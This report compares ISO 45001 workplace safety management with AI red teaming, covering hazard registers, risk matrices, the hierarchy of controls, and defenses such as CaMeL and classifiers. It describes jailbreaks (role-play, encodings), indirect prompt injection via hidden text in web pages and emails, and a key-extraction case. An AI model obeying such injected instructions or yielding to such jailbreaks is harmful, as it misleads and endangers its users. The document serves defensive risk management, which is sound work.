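# Occupational health and safety management systems as a model for AI red teaming programs

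## How workplace safety management systems and AI red teaming work

An occupational health and safety management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records that an employer uses to set goals for protecting its workers and to check that it meets them. Factories, mines, hospitals and offices use these systems, most of which run on a repeating cycle in which employers find hazards, control them, measure how well the controls work, and learn from what goes wrong. AI red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find flaws in an AI system. It is much newer and its methods are less settled, and guides to it still warn against treating it as a single check before launch. The workplace cycle is therefore a natural place to look for a structure that red teaming could borrow.

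### ISO 45001 and where it came from

The main international standard for these systems is ISO 45001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in March 2018. Its drafters started from OHSAS 18001, a specification that an international consortium of standards bodies, academic institutions and safety organizations issued in 1999 and revised in 2007. The Chartered Quality Institute's *ISO 45001:2018* (2018), a guide for auditors, puts the number of OHSAS 18001 certifications at about 160,000 by the end of 2015.

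ISO had published standards for quality and environmental management over twenty years earlier. In the same guide, David Smith, who chaired the ISO 45001 committee, gives several reasons for the delay. Countries regulate workplace safety in different ways, and some people feared that an ISO standard would conflict with national rules. Australia, Canada and other countries had well-established standards of their own. Certification costs money, and some people worried that the standard would become a source of business for consultants.

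ISO 45001:2018 gives senior managers more responsibility than OHSAS 18001 did, and workers a larger part in decisions. It also explicitly requires management of change, which means reassessing risks before a planned change takes effect. It has the same structure as ISO's other management standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for organizations that develop or use AI.

The clauses of ISO 45001 follow a cycle called plan-do-check-act. *Plan-Do-Check-Act in ISO 45001:2018*, from the American standards institute ANSI, matches planning (clause 6) to the plan step, support and operation (clauses 7 and 8) to do, performance evaluation (clause 9) to check, and improvement (clause 10) to act. It places leadership and worker participation (clause 5) at the center. *Plan / Do / Check / Act (PDCA)* (2022), from the Canadian standards body CSA Group, notes that an organization can apply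 the cycle to a single element of one program, which is about the size of a red teaming program.

### One unguarded machine

One example is a press in a small workshop, with a drive belt exposed at hand height. The clause numbers below follow *Overview of New Approach in ISO 45001:2015 by clauses*, a comparison by BSI, the British standards body. Its title misprints the standard's year.

Clause 6.1.2 requires an ongoing process for identifying hazards, which are sources with the potential to cause injury or ill health. The workshop has to consider its equipment, past incidents, passers-by, and both routine and non-routine work. Non-routine work matters here because the belt may be most dangerous when somebody is clearing a jam. The people who run the press help identify hazards. The workshop then assesses the risk, which combines how likely the belt is to hurt someone with how bad the injury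 would be, and it has to account for the controls already in place. If the only control is a warning sign, the assessment should reflect that a sign does little to prevent injury.

Clause 8.1.2 sets the order of preference for the workshop's response: remove the hazard, substitute something less dangerous, put in an engineering control, change how people work, and only then rely on protective equipment. If the workshop can't afford a press with an enclosed drive, it fits a guard with a switch that cuts the power when the guard opens. Gloves would be poor protection because a belt can catch them too.

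Under clause 9.1, the workshop decides what to monitor, by what method, how often and against what criteria. A supervisor might check every week that the guard is in place and that the switch works. For the internal audit (9.2), an auditor chosen for objectivity checks whether the weekly checks happen and whether the whole safety management system meets both the standard and the workshop's own rules. In the management review (9.3), top management looks at incidents, audit results and whether resources are adequate, then decides what to change. For example, it might decide to fund the enclosed press after all.

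Some months later an operator takes the guard off to clear a jam, and the belt catches and tears a sleeve. Nobody is hurt, but the standard still counts this as an incident because its definition includes events that could have caused injury. Clause 10.2 requires the workshop to deal with the immediate problem, investigate with the workers' participation, find the cause, and ask whether something similar has happened or could happen elsewhere. If the press jams five times a shift and the guard takes ten minutes to unbolt, telling operators to leave the guard on would not address the cause. A hinged guard or a fix for the jamming would be better. The workshop then assesses its chosen change for new hazards, checks later that it worked, and keeps a record. The entry for the press goes back into the plan step with better information.

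Nothing in this sequence sets a number that the workshop must reach. DPS's *ISO/DIS 45001*, a catalogue page of the Albanian standards directorate, reprints the official scope statement, according to which the standard "does not state specific criteria for OH&S performance" and does not prescribe the system's design. Employers set their own objectives. In principle, a workshop with several hand injuries a year and a workshop with none can both conform, as long as each runs the required processes and keeps working to improve. ISO (2018) lists fewer injuries among the standard's benefits, but they are a hoped-for result of the processes rather than a requirement.

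The same scope statement excludes product safety, except where a product endangers workers or other interested parties. A company that builds a chatbot could be certified for the safety of its offices without learning anything about the chatbot. The standard can therefore be applied to red teaming only by analogy.

ISO is now revising the standard for the first time. It released a draft in June 2026. DQS, a German certification body, says voting closes on 8 September 2026 and expects publication in 2027. DNV, another certifier, thinks publication is likely in the second half of that year. Until then the 2018 edition applies, with a 2024 amendment on climate change. DNV calls the changes in the draft moderate. Much of the new material concerns mental health, well-being and remote work, which has little bearing on red teaming, but two smaller changes are more relevant. The draft adds new and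 changing technologies to what employers must consider when looking for hazards. It also requires employers to document the results of their risk assessments, while the 2018 edition requires them to document only the methods and criteria.

### What an AI red team does

The most quoted definition of AI red teaming comes from a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, quote it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) instead defines red teaming as a way to check, from an attacker's point of view, whether an organization's countermeasures work. One exercise can do both, but looking for unknown weaknesses and testing existing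 defenses are different activities, and they would fall under different clauses of a workplace safety management standard.

A jailbreak, one of two very common kinds of attack, is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. For example, a bookshop's AI assistant might be told never to give away the ending of a mystery novel. When a customer asks for the murderer's name, the assistant politely refuses. The customer then asks it to play the detective, retired and writing memoirs about the case, and the assistant names the murderer in the memoirs. Role-play is one of the standard techniques in the Japanese guide, along with disguising a request in Morse code or Pig Latin.

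In a prompt injection, the hostile instructions are inside material that the AI system reads. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page. The page's owner has hidden an instruction in white text on a white background for any AI that reads the page to finish with a poem about turnips, and the assistant adds one to the summary. The user has done nothing wrong and may never learn why the poem appeared. The Japanese guide calls this the indirect form of the attack. It matters most for systems that can act, because the hidden text could as easily be an instruction to make a payment or delete a file.

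A red teaming program starts by setting its scope. Suppose a shop wants to test an assistant that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds. It has to decide whether the red team attacks the model alone or the model together with its filters, its access to orders and the refund tool. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for red teaming at both levels, with the system-level work spanning seven stages from first idea to retirement. The shop also has to choose which version to test. Ahmad and colleagues note that testing an early version, without its safeguards, shows the underlying risk but can produce findings that are obsolete by the time the product is ready.

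The next step is the threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can reach. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks, for example, whether the attacker can only type messages to the system, or can also plant text in the output of its tools or write to its memory. For the shop, a plausible attacker is a customer who can send email, has no inside access and wants a refund for goods they kept. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contends that AI red teams often fail to model threats rigorously, and that conventional cybersecurity teams, who model the goals and methods of specific adversaries, are better at focusing limited effort on the weaknesses that real attackers would use.

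The team then attacks the system. Automated tools quickly run through collections of known attacks, and human experts investigate odd behavior that the tools can't interpret. The Japanese guide also suggests using AI agents to devise new attacks from a stated objective. The team keeps records detailed enough for someone to repeat each attack later. At OpenAI, according to Ahmad and colleagues, a typical record includes the prompt, the model's response, the category of the finding, a risk level and the tester's reasons for choosing that level.

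Triage means deciding which findings matter and how soon to deal with them. It also means deciding whether a behavior is a flaw at all, which the workshop never had to do with its drive belt. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as a key challenge after a campaign. Some outputs plainly break an existing policy, but where no policy exists, the company has to write one or decide what it wants the model to do. A refund for goods the customer kept is easy to judge, but much of what a red team finds is less clear.

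The Japanese guide makes the manager who develops and provides the system responsible for the fix, and requires the attackers to be independent of that manager. It recommends working in stages, with emergency measures first and fundamental ones later. The shop might cap automatic refunds the same afternoon, then spend a month separating customers' text from the assistant's instructions. Deadlines for fixes are less common in AI red teaming than workplace practice might lead one to expect. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which discusses red teams that test the security of AI laboratories, proposes setting deadlines in specifications. Its example allows two weeks for urgent vulnerabilities and four for high-priority ones, with a retest to confirm that each fix works.

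To retest, the team replays the recorded attack. The same input can produce different outputs, so one failed replay is weak evidence that the fix worked. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends turning every discovered attack into an automated test that each new release must pass. OpenAI did something similar after red teamers found that GPT-4o, its 2024 voice model, sometimes imitated the user's voice. The company used their data to build a safeguard and an evaluation that detects departures from the preset voices.

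An organization can do all of this just once, before release, but the system keeps changing afterward. Developers update the model, rewrite its instructions and connect it to new tools, and any of these changes can undo a fix or open a new weakness. The Japanese guide therefore calls for further rounds after release, both periodically and in response to such changes, and advises organizations to make red teaming part of their overall management system. Yet it also says that the red team should dissolve once management has approved the improvement plan, before anyone has confirmed that the improvements work. A company that follows this advice depends on its records and on whoever is responsible for the follow-up. If both are unreliable, each round starts over without building on earlier ones.

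### The two cycles together

| Step | Workplace system under ISO 45001 | Recurring AI red teaming program |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Identify hazards, assess risks, set objectives | Set the scope, write the threat model, explore for unknown weaknesses |
| Do | Put controls in place, manage changes | Install safeguards, fix findings |
| Check | Monitor controls, audit the system, hold a management review | Attack the safeguards, replay old attacks, report to management |
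| Act | Investigate incidents, correct causes, revise the system | Trace findings to their causes, add tests, revise the threat model |

Attacking appears twice in the right-hand column, in the plan step and in the check step. When an attack fails during the check step, the team learns that a particular safeguard held against that attack. The team learns less when a broad search in the plan step finds nothing, because there may be weaknesses where nobody looked. The audit has no close counterpart among the attacks. A red team tests the AI system, much as the supervisor tests the guard on the press, while the auditor checks whether the testing is done properly.

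No published work seems to apply the whole workplace system to AI red teaming, so this section draws on separate literatures and infers the pairings in the table. Researchers have explored narrower borrowings since at least 2023, when Rismani and colleagues studied whether established safety engineering frameworks could help people who build machine learning systems, and Koessler and Schuett reviewed risk assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence.

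Registers, deadlines and audits from workplace safety seem transferable to AI red teaming, since they govern what an organization does and depend little on the kind of danger. It is less clear whether controls and measurements would transfer. A sound guard on a drive belt keeps stopping hands until it wears out or somebody removes it, but people deliberately try to get past an AI system's filter and can change their attack when one fails.

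## Hazard registers and records of AI vulnerabilities

A workshop with an exposed drive belt on a press would normally record the hazard in a hazard register, which has one entry for each known hazard. A typical entry lists the hazard, who it could harm, the controls already in place, a risk rating, an owner responsible for dealing with the hazard, and the next review date. The entry for the press might describe a drive belt exposed at hand height that could harm operators, cleaners and visitors, list a warning sign as the only control, and rate the risk as high. It might name the workshop manager as the owner and 1 March as the next review date.

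New entries come from inspections, complaints, incidents and planned changes such as buying a machine. Staff update an entry when they add a control or learn something new. Once the workshop has fitted the guard, the manager can lower the rating, but the entry should stay open because the belt is still there and the guard can come off. The manager closes the entry when the workshop scraps the press or replaces it with one that has an enclosed drive. The operator's sleeve tore months after the guard was fitted, so closing the entry on the day of fitting would have been too early.

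A red team's findings need similar treatment. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that organizations should track the issues they find, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes cause no new problems. It calls red teaming without these steps "merely a performative exercise". It also acknowledges that organizations don't have to address every risk. A register for AI systems therefore needs to show which weaknesses management has accepted and name the manager who made each decision.

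### Risk ratings and the matrix

Many registers take the risk rating from a matrix with categories of likelihood on one axis, categories of severity on the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some AI developers include basic risk matrices in their frontier safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks.

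Risk matrices are quick and easy to use but crude. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, so the matrix ranks the ten-pound leak higher, even though the one-ounce leak loses more than 50 pounds a week.

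Cox also proved that a matrix can do worse than chance when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe events are rarer. The proof needs only two categories on each axis. Events low on both axes are rated low, events high on both are rated high, and the rest are rated medium. Suppose that frequency is the annual probability of an event, severity is the loss as a fraction of $100,000, and both axes divide at one half. Risk is frequency times severity. In Cox's example, frequency falls linearly as severity rises, and here the line can be frequency = 0.75 − severity.

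The matrix rates an event with a 35% chance of costing $40,000 as a low risk, because both values are below one half. It rates an event with a 5% chance of costing $70,000 as a medium risk. The expected yearly losses are $14,000 and $3,500, so the matrix ranks the two events in the wrong order.

The same thing happens with every such pair. Along the line, risk equals severity × (0.75 − severity), which peaks at a severity of 0.375 and falls on both sides. The low cell covers severities from 0.25 to 0.5, where the risk is at least 0.125. The medium cells cover the two ends of the line, where the risk is below 0.125. Anyone who used this matrix to choose the greater of a low and a medium risk would be wrong every time, which is worse than choosing at random.

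Better design can't fully solve the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that works through the proof, explains that lines of equal risk are curved while cell edges are straight, so they can never match. Cox therefore set three modest requirements. The top rating must always mean more risk than the bottom one, a small increase in risk must not move the rating from bottom to top, and equal risks must get equal ratings at the extremes. Only one way of rating the cells in a three-by-three matrix meets all three requirements. It gives the top rating to a single corner cell and the bottom rating to everything in the lowest likelihood row, including catastrophes, which poorly suits an AI company whose main worry is a rare disaster.

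It is less clear how often matrices fail this badly in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested a matrix on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from blood transfusions. The severe infections were much rarer (a correlation of −0.81), as Cox's argument requires. The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the matrix still put the real low and medium risks in the right order. The researchers found a reversal only after generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

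People also have trouble reading risk matrices. Sutherland and Protopopescu, in *Which risk should I fix?*, report that members of the public who used a standard matrix got 7 of 18 risk comparisons right. A version with larger cells for greater risks raised the score to 11. People also preferred to move a risk from one color to another even when a different choice would have reduced risk more, and highly numerate people showed this bias most.

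The likelihood and severity of AI findings probably have the negative correlation that Cox warned about. A chatbot may give away the ending of a novel every day, while a theft of customer records is rare. Likelihood is also hard to estimate when an attacker decides whether and when to strike. A register can still include a rating, but the severity, evidence and reasons should appear next to it so that readers don't have to rely on the color of a cell in a risk matrix.

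### Existing records of AI vulnerabilities

Microsoft's AI red team, formed in 2018, had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the five-part scheme the team uses to model its findings: the system under test, the actor the team imitates, the methods of attack, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. The actor can be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. An attack can exploit several weaknesses, each of which may need several fixes.

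Microsoft's scheme has no fields for an owner, a risk rating, a retest date or a closing condition. This is partly because Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while the product teams develop the fixes. Bullwinkel and colleagues encourage others to add tools that make findings easier to track. A company that adopted the scheme unchanged would describe each hazard well but would record only about half of what a hazard register needs.

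Microsoft's team labels its attacks, where it can, with terms from ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as stealing data or avoiding detection. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, the May 2026 release has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. The September 2025 release had 66 techniques and 33 case studies. New releases now come monthly, according to Cunningham and Dotter's *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026). A register that cites ATLAS should therefore note which release it used.

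Each technique has a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines by the evidence for the technique. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. These levels are easier to defend than a guess at probability, and a company could copy them into its own register. But they don't indicate how often attackers use a technique or whether it would work on a particular product.

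In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file behind the catalogue, technique records have no fields for severity, owner or fix status. The case studies name the attacker, target and date, and some mention what happened next. One concerns MathGPT, an application that turned math questions into code and ran it. In 2023 a user got it to reveal its GPT-3 access key. The teams responsible blocked some prompts and replaced the key, but the case study doesn't mention a retest.

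Other public databases record different things. CVE, which MITRE also operates, assigns identification numbers to flaws in particular products. These can include machine learning flaws, such as CVE-2019-20634, which let researchers build a copy of Proofpoint's email filter and use it to write messages that got past the real one. A jailbreak that works on many companies' models is harder to record in CVE, since there may be no single product to patch. The AI Incident Database records events, and the AI Vulnerability Database records weaknesses. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users provoked into posting abuse in 2016, appears in both of these and in ATLAS, so adding up the records would count it three times.

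All of these can help a red team decide what to look for, much as a general checklist helps a factory inspector. They can't replace a company's own register, because none of them records whether that company's assistant is vulnerable or who is fixing the problem.

### What counts as one entry

A workshop's hazard register lists a machine's drive belt once, without a separate entry for every sleeve, cuff and finger the belt could catch. An AI red team can more easily make the mistake of listing every prompt separately instead of the vulnerability the prompts exploit, because much of what it produces is prompts.

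Automated tools can multiply the entries in a vulnerability register. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red teaming software, can generate variations of a prompt and convert them into different encodings. One attack in 20 phrasings, 10 encodings and 5 languages makes 1,000 prompts. If each prompt gets its own entry, the register gains 1,000 entries that all describe one weakness. If a new filter then blocked 950 of the prompts, 95% of these entries would be closed, but an attacker could still exploit the weakness with any of the other 50 prompts.

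ISO warns, in guidance quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, that users of a risk matrix can't add risks together, so no number of low risks makes a medium one. Prompts are valuable as evidence, but a list of them can't be complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it.

Entries by vulnerability class are closer to the workshop's practice. They group findings that share a cause and could share a fix, and they work well when the team knows the cause. In one of Microsoft's cases, a video application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a video-processing tool, and a malicious file could make it contact internal systems. This weakness is listed as CWE-918 in a public list of software weaknesses. The product team updated the tool and isolated it from the network.

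The cause is harder to identify when the weakness is in the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they have little insight into why a particular prompt works or which other prompts would work. In their case studies, they list insufficient or improper safety training as the weakness behind an image jailbreak, an automated phone scam and a chatbot's handling of distressed users. An entry that broad would have no obvious fix and might never be closed. It is more practical to group attacks that a single fix would stop. If stripping out hidden text stops instructions in white lettering but not instructions inside an attached picture, the team should split the entry.

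A third option is to list possible harms, such as "the assistant sends a customer's data to a stranger". Managers can judge how serious each harm would be, and the entry stays relevant when the company changes models. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from impacts when planning a red team operation. But a single harm can have a dozen causes in different parts of the product, so no one person could fix them all.

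A register probably works best when each entry is a vulnerability class, with the prompts attached as evidence and the possible harms listed in a field that managers can sort by. When the cause is unknown, the class is a working guess, and retests will show whether the team needs to split it.

### An entry for an email assistant

Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarizes a user's emails. A scammer sends a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant put a malicious link in its summary. The entry below is for an invented company with such an assistant. Its technique number comes from MITRE's *Indirect* page, which covers indirect prompt injection.

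| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | EA-014, opened 1 December 2026 |
| System | Email assistant, version 3.2. It reads the inbox and displays summaries with links. It cannot send email. |
| Weakness | The model follows instructions in the emails it reads, and the display accepts any link the model writes. |
| Attacker and method | Anyone who can email the user; indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) |
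| Possible harm | The user clicks the link and installs malware or gives away a password. |
| Who could be harmed | Users, and anyone whose messages are in their inboxes |
| Evidence | 12 test emails, 50 attempts with each. The link appeared in 84 of 600 summaries (14%). Prompts and outputs are in a restricted file. |
| Existing safeguard | A filter for known attack phrases, switched on during the test |
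| Rating | High. The harm is serious and an attacker needs only an email address. No estimate of yearly likelihood. |
| Owner | Head of the email product |
| New safeguard | From 3 December, no links in summaries. From 8 January, the display program allows only links to approved sites. |
| Retest date | 15 January 2027, by a tester who did not build the safeguard |
| Condition for a lower rating | No unapproved link in 600 replays or in 600 attempts with new attacks, and a code review finds no way around the link check. |
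| Closing condition | The company permanently removes links from summaries or retires the assistant. |
| Next review | 15 July 2027, or before any change to the model, its instructions or its tools |

Each email gets 50 attempts because the model's output varies. Even 600 failures in a row would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 0.5% for those attacks, assuming the attempts are independent. They would not provide an estimate for untried attacks, which is why the entry also calls for a code review. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, so the company needs to know what the display program will do when the model writes a bad link.

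Like the guard on the press, the link check can justify a lower rating, but the weakness in the model is still there and a later update could remove the check. The entry also covers only links. If a hidden instruction can make the summary include a scammer's phone number, the company needs another entry, because a link check wouldn't stop that.

### Who can read the register

A workshop can post its hazard register on the wall. Reading about a hazardous belt doesn't make it more dangerous, and workers can't easily help identify hazards if they can't see the list. But an entry describing a vulnerability in an email assistant would be useful to a scammer, at least until the company installs a safeguard. MITRE lists searching for published analyses of AI vulnerabilities as an attack technique, with a maturity level of Demonstrated.

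Too much secrecy also causes problems. Engineers building a calendar assistant may repeat the mistake if they don't know that the email assistant follows instructions in messages. Support staff who know about the malicious links are more likely to recognize when a customer's complaint describes an attack. One solution is to let everyone who builds or supports the company's AI products read each entry's weakness, owner, dates and status, but restrict the working prompts to the red team and the people making the fix.

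MITRE's AI incident-sharing scheme, launched in 2024, is a precedent for this kind of split between organizations. Anyone can submit a report, but only trusted contributors receive the data, which MITRE anonymizes first. *Threat informed defense to secure AI* (2024), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, compares the scheme to ASIAS, a similar one for aviation.

Access rules also have to cover the company's own AI tools. Many companies let an assistant search their internal documents, and an attacker who manipulates the assistant might read the register through it. The September 2025 release of ATLAS added a technique for collecting data from the databases that such assistants use. The evidence file is a hazard even without an attacker, because it contains working prompt injections. If an employee asks an assistant to summarize the file, the assistant may follow one of them.

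## The hierarchy of controls and retesting after a fix

The owner of a register entry has to choose a control. For its press, the workshop followed an order of preference that safety professionals call the hierarchy of controls. Its five levels, from most to least preferred, are elimination, substitution, engineering controls such as guards, administrative controls such as rules and training, and protective equipment.

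Elimination could mean scrapping the press and buying the parts from a supplier. An administrative control could be an instruction to switch the press off before clearing a jam.

### Why the order runs this way

NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* (2016), an infographic from the US government's workplace safety research institute, explains that the top three levels are more effective because they work "without significant human interaction". A rule works only when people follow it. Suppose the press jams five times in each of 250 shifts a year, and operators remember to switch it off 99% of the time. They will still reach toward a moving belt about 12 times a year. A working cut-off switch stops the belt whether or not they remember.

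*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a shorter version of the hierarchy from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which puts inherently safe design first, then guards, then information for users. The guide assumes that safety built into a product is likely to last, while guards can fail or be defeated and users may not follow instructions.

The reasoning behind the hierarchy is easier to find than good measurements of how well it works. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* had only limited sources for most types of intervention, and the reviewers could not assess publication bias, the tendency for successful trials to be published more often than unsuccessful ones. The hierarchy is a sensible default, but an employer still has to check that a particular guard works.

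An older NIOSH page, also called *Hierarchy of Controls*, notes that elimination and substitution can be cheap and simple while a process is still being designed, but tend to be the hardest controls to add to an existing process.

### An AI version of the hierarchy

No published source seems to map all five levels onto AI safeguards, so the pairings below are inferences. Most of the AI examples involve the shop's assistant that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds.

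| Level | Press | AI system | What the control still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Buy the parts ready-made | Take away the refund tool, or keep dangerous material out of a model's training data | Nobody restores the tool or supplies the material another way |
| Substitution | Press with an enclosed drive | Use a less capable model | The replacement has no worse weakness |
| Engineering control | Guard with a cut-off switch | Separate trusted instructions from untrusted data; block bad requests with a classifier | Correct code, or correct judgments by the classifier |
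| Administrative control | Rule about clearing jams | Refusal training, usage rules, approval by staff | The model or person behaves correctly every time |
| Protective equipment | Gloves | Warnings to users | The user notices the warning and acts on it |

If the assistant has no way to issue refunds, no email can trick it into issuing one, but staff have to handle every refund themselves. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) highlights designs that make this kind of trade-off deliberately, by limiting an AI agent so that it can't carry out arbitrary tasks.

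Substituting a less capable model can make a system more vulnerable to prompt injection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same 949 prompt injection tests on five models without any special defense. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against the more capable Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Replacing Fable 5 with GPT-4.1 as a precaution would therefore have let many more attacks succeed. The rate was also low, at 2.1%, for the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but that model completed only 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' instructions.

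For the control at the bottom of the table, the shop could ask an employee to approve each refund. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, warn of prompt fatigue, in which people who see too many security prompts approve them without reading them. Approval is therefore probably more useful for a few large refunds than for every small one.

The most disputed entry is refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) discusses training on human feedback, a common way to teach refusals, under hazard elimination, though it acknowledges that jailbreaks remain possible. It puts guardrails under risk reduction, alongside protective equipment in a nuclear plant. Ziosi and colleagues instead describe measures that act on the model, including this kind of training, as "technical engineering controls".

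Refusal training seems closer to a rule than to a guard, even though it comes with the product and a user can't forget to put it on. The dangerous ability is still in the model, which has to recognize each harmful request and decline it, much as an operator has to remember the rule about jams. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies.

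One way to place a safeguard in the hierarchy is to ask whether it would still protect the shop if the model did exactly what an attacker wanted. Removing the refund tool would, as would a refund cap that ordinary software enforces, but refusal training would not. A separate classifier can still block the model's output, but it is also a model that can make mistakes, so it belongs somewhere between a guard and a rule.

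### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could be safer because it had never learned something. They worked with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers of these models can't rely on outside filters, because whoever downloads a model can leave them off.

The researchers filtered the training data in two stages to remove documents related to biological threats. A keyword search passed every document with fewer than two suspicious terms, which was about 92% of the main training set. A small classifier could then check the rest and keep documents about harmless biology. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword search flagged. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering.

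They measured the result with biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. They first had to fix the standard multiple-choice test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. On a harder version that hid the alternative answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not decline overall.

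The filtering also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of dangerous material. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, typically fail after a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

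The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing as the training. This adds little computing for a developer about to train a model, but a company that already has one would need to train again from scratch, which fits NIOSH's point about timing.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find the information anyway, so the model may add little. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity. The researchers suspect this is because precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a model can be rude without having learned any particular fact. Their models were also small by current standards, and multiple-choice questions only roughly measure what a model could help somebody do.

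### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a defense against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It assumes that a model may obey hostile text and limits what can happen if it does. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design, which uses two models and an interpreter, a program that runs the system's plan.

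Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in the team's messages and tell him that the meeting is at three.

1. The planning model sees the request but not the messages. It writes a short program: fetch the messages, extract Bob's address, send him the text.
2. The interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a second model, which can read the messages but can't use any tools.
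3. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and either allows or refuses the action.

A hidden instruction in the messages can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads it. The instruction could still make the second model return a scammer's address as Bob's. A policy that blocks email to addresses from untrusted sources would prevent this, but Bob's real address comes from the same messages, so the policy would also block the legitimate email unless the user approved it. Tallam and Miller attribute many of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks to treating all untrusted data as equally risky.

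They reported that it completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. In a rerun for *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while SecureClaw completed 59. The gap between the two CaMeL results probably reflects different models and settings, so a company should measure the loss on its own tasks. On a different benchmark, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but only 13.4 points on the two strongest.

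It is also expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended system on the median task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes tasks that don't fit the design because the untrusted data itself specifies the steps to take. For example, an assistant told to "do what the supplier's email asks" can't plan its work without reading the email.

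CaMeL doesn't check the assistant's final reply to the user either. It could stop an email assistant from forwarding private files, but the malicious link in entry EA-014 could still appear in a summary. The company would also need its link check.

### Classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first published version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. This version raised computing costs by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

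Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe its replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further testing had uncovered two classes of attack, both of which worked because each classifier saw only part of the conversation. The researchers therefore built a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run than the old pair.

Screening in two stages reduced the extra computing. A probe, which is a detector that needs very little computing, reads the model's internal activity as it writes and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block. The final version needed 3.5% of the old pair's extra computing. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

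Red teamers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which the researchers define as an attack that gets usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The old pair had 13 in 695,000 attempts. The new rate is just over a quarter of the old one, but it is based on a single vulnerability, so an improvement is likely but its size is uncertain. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none if the attempts are independent.

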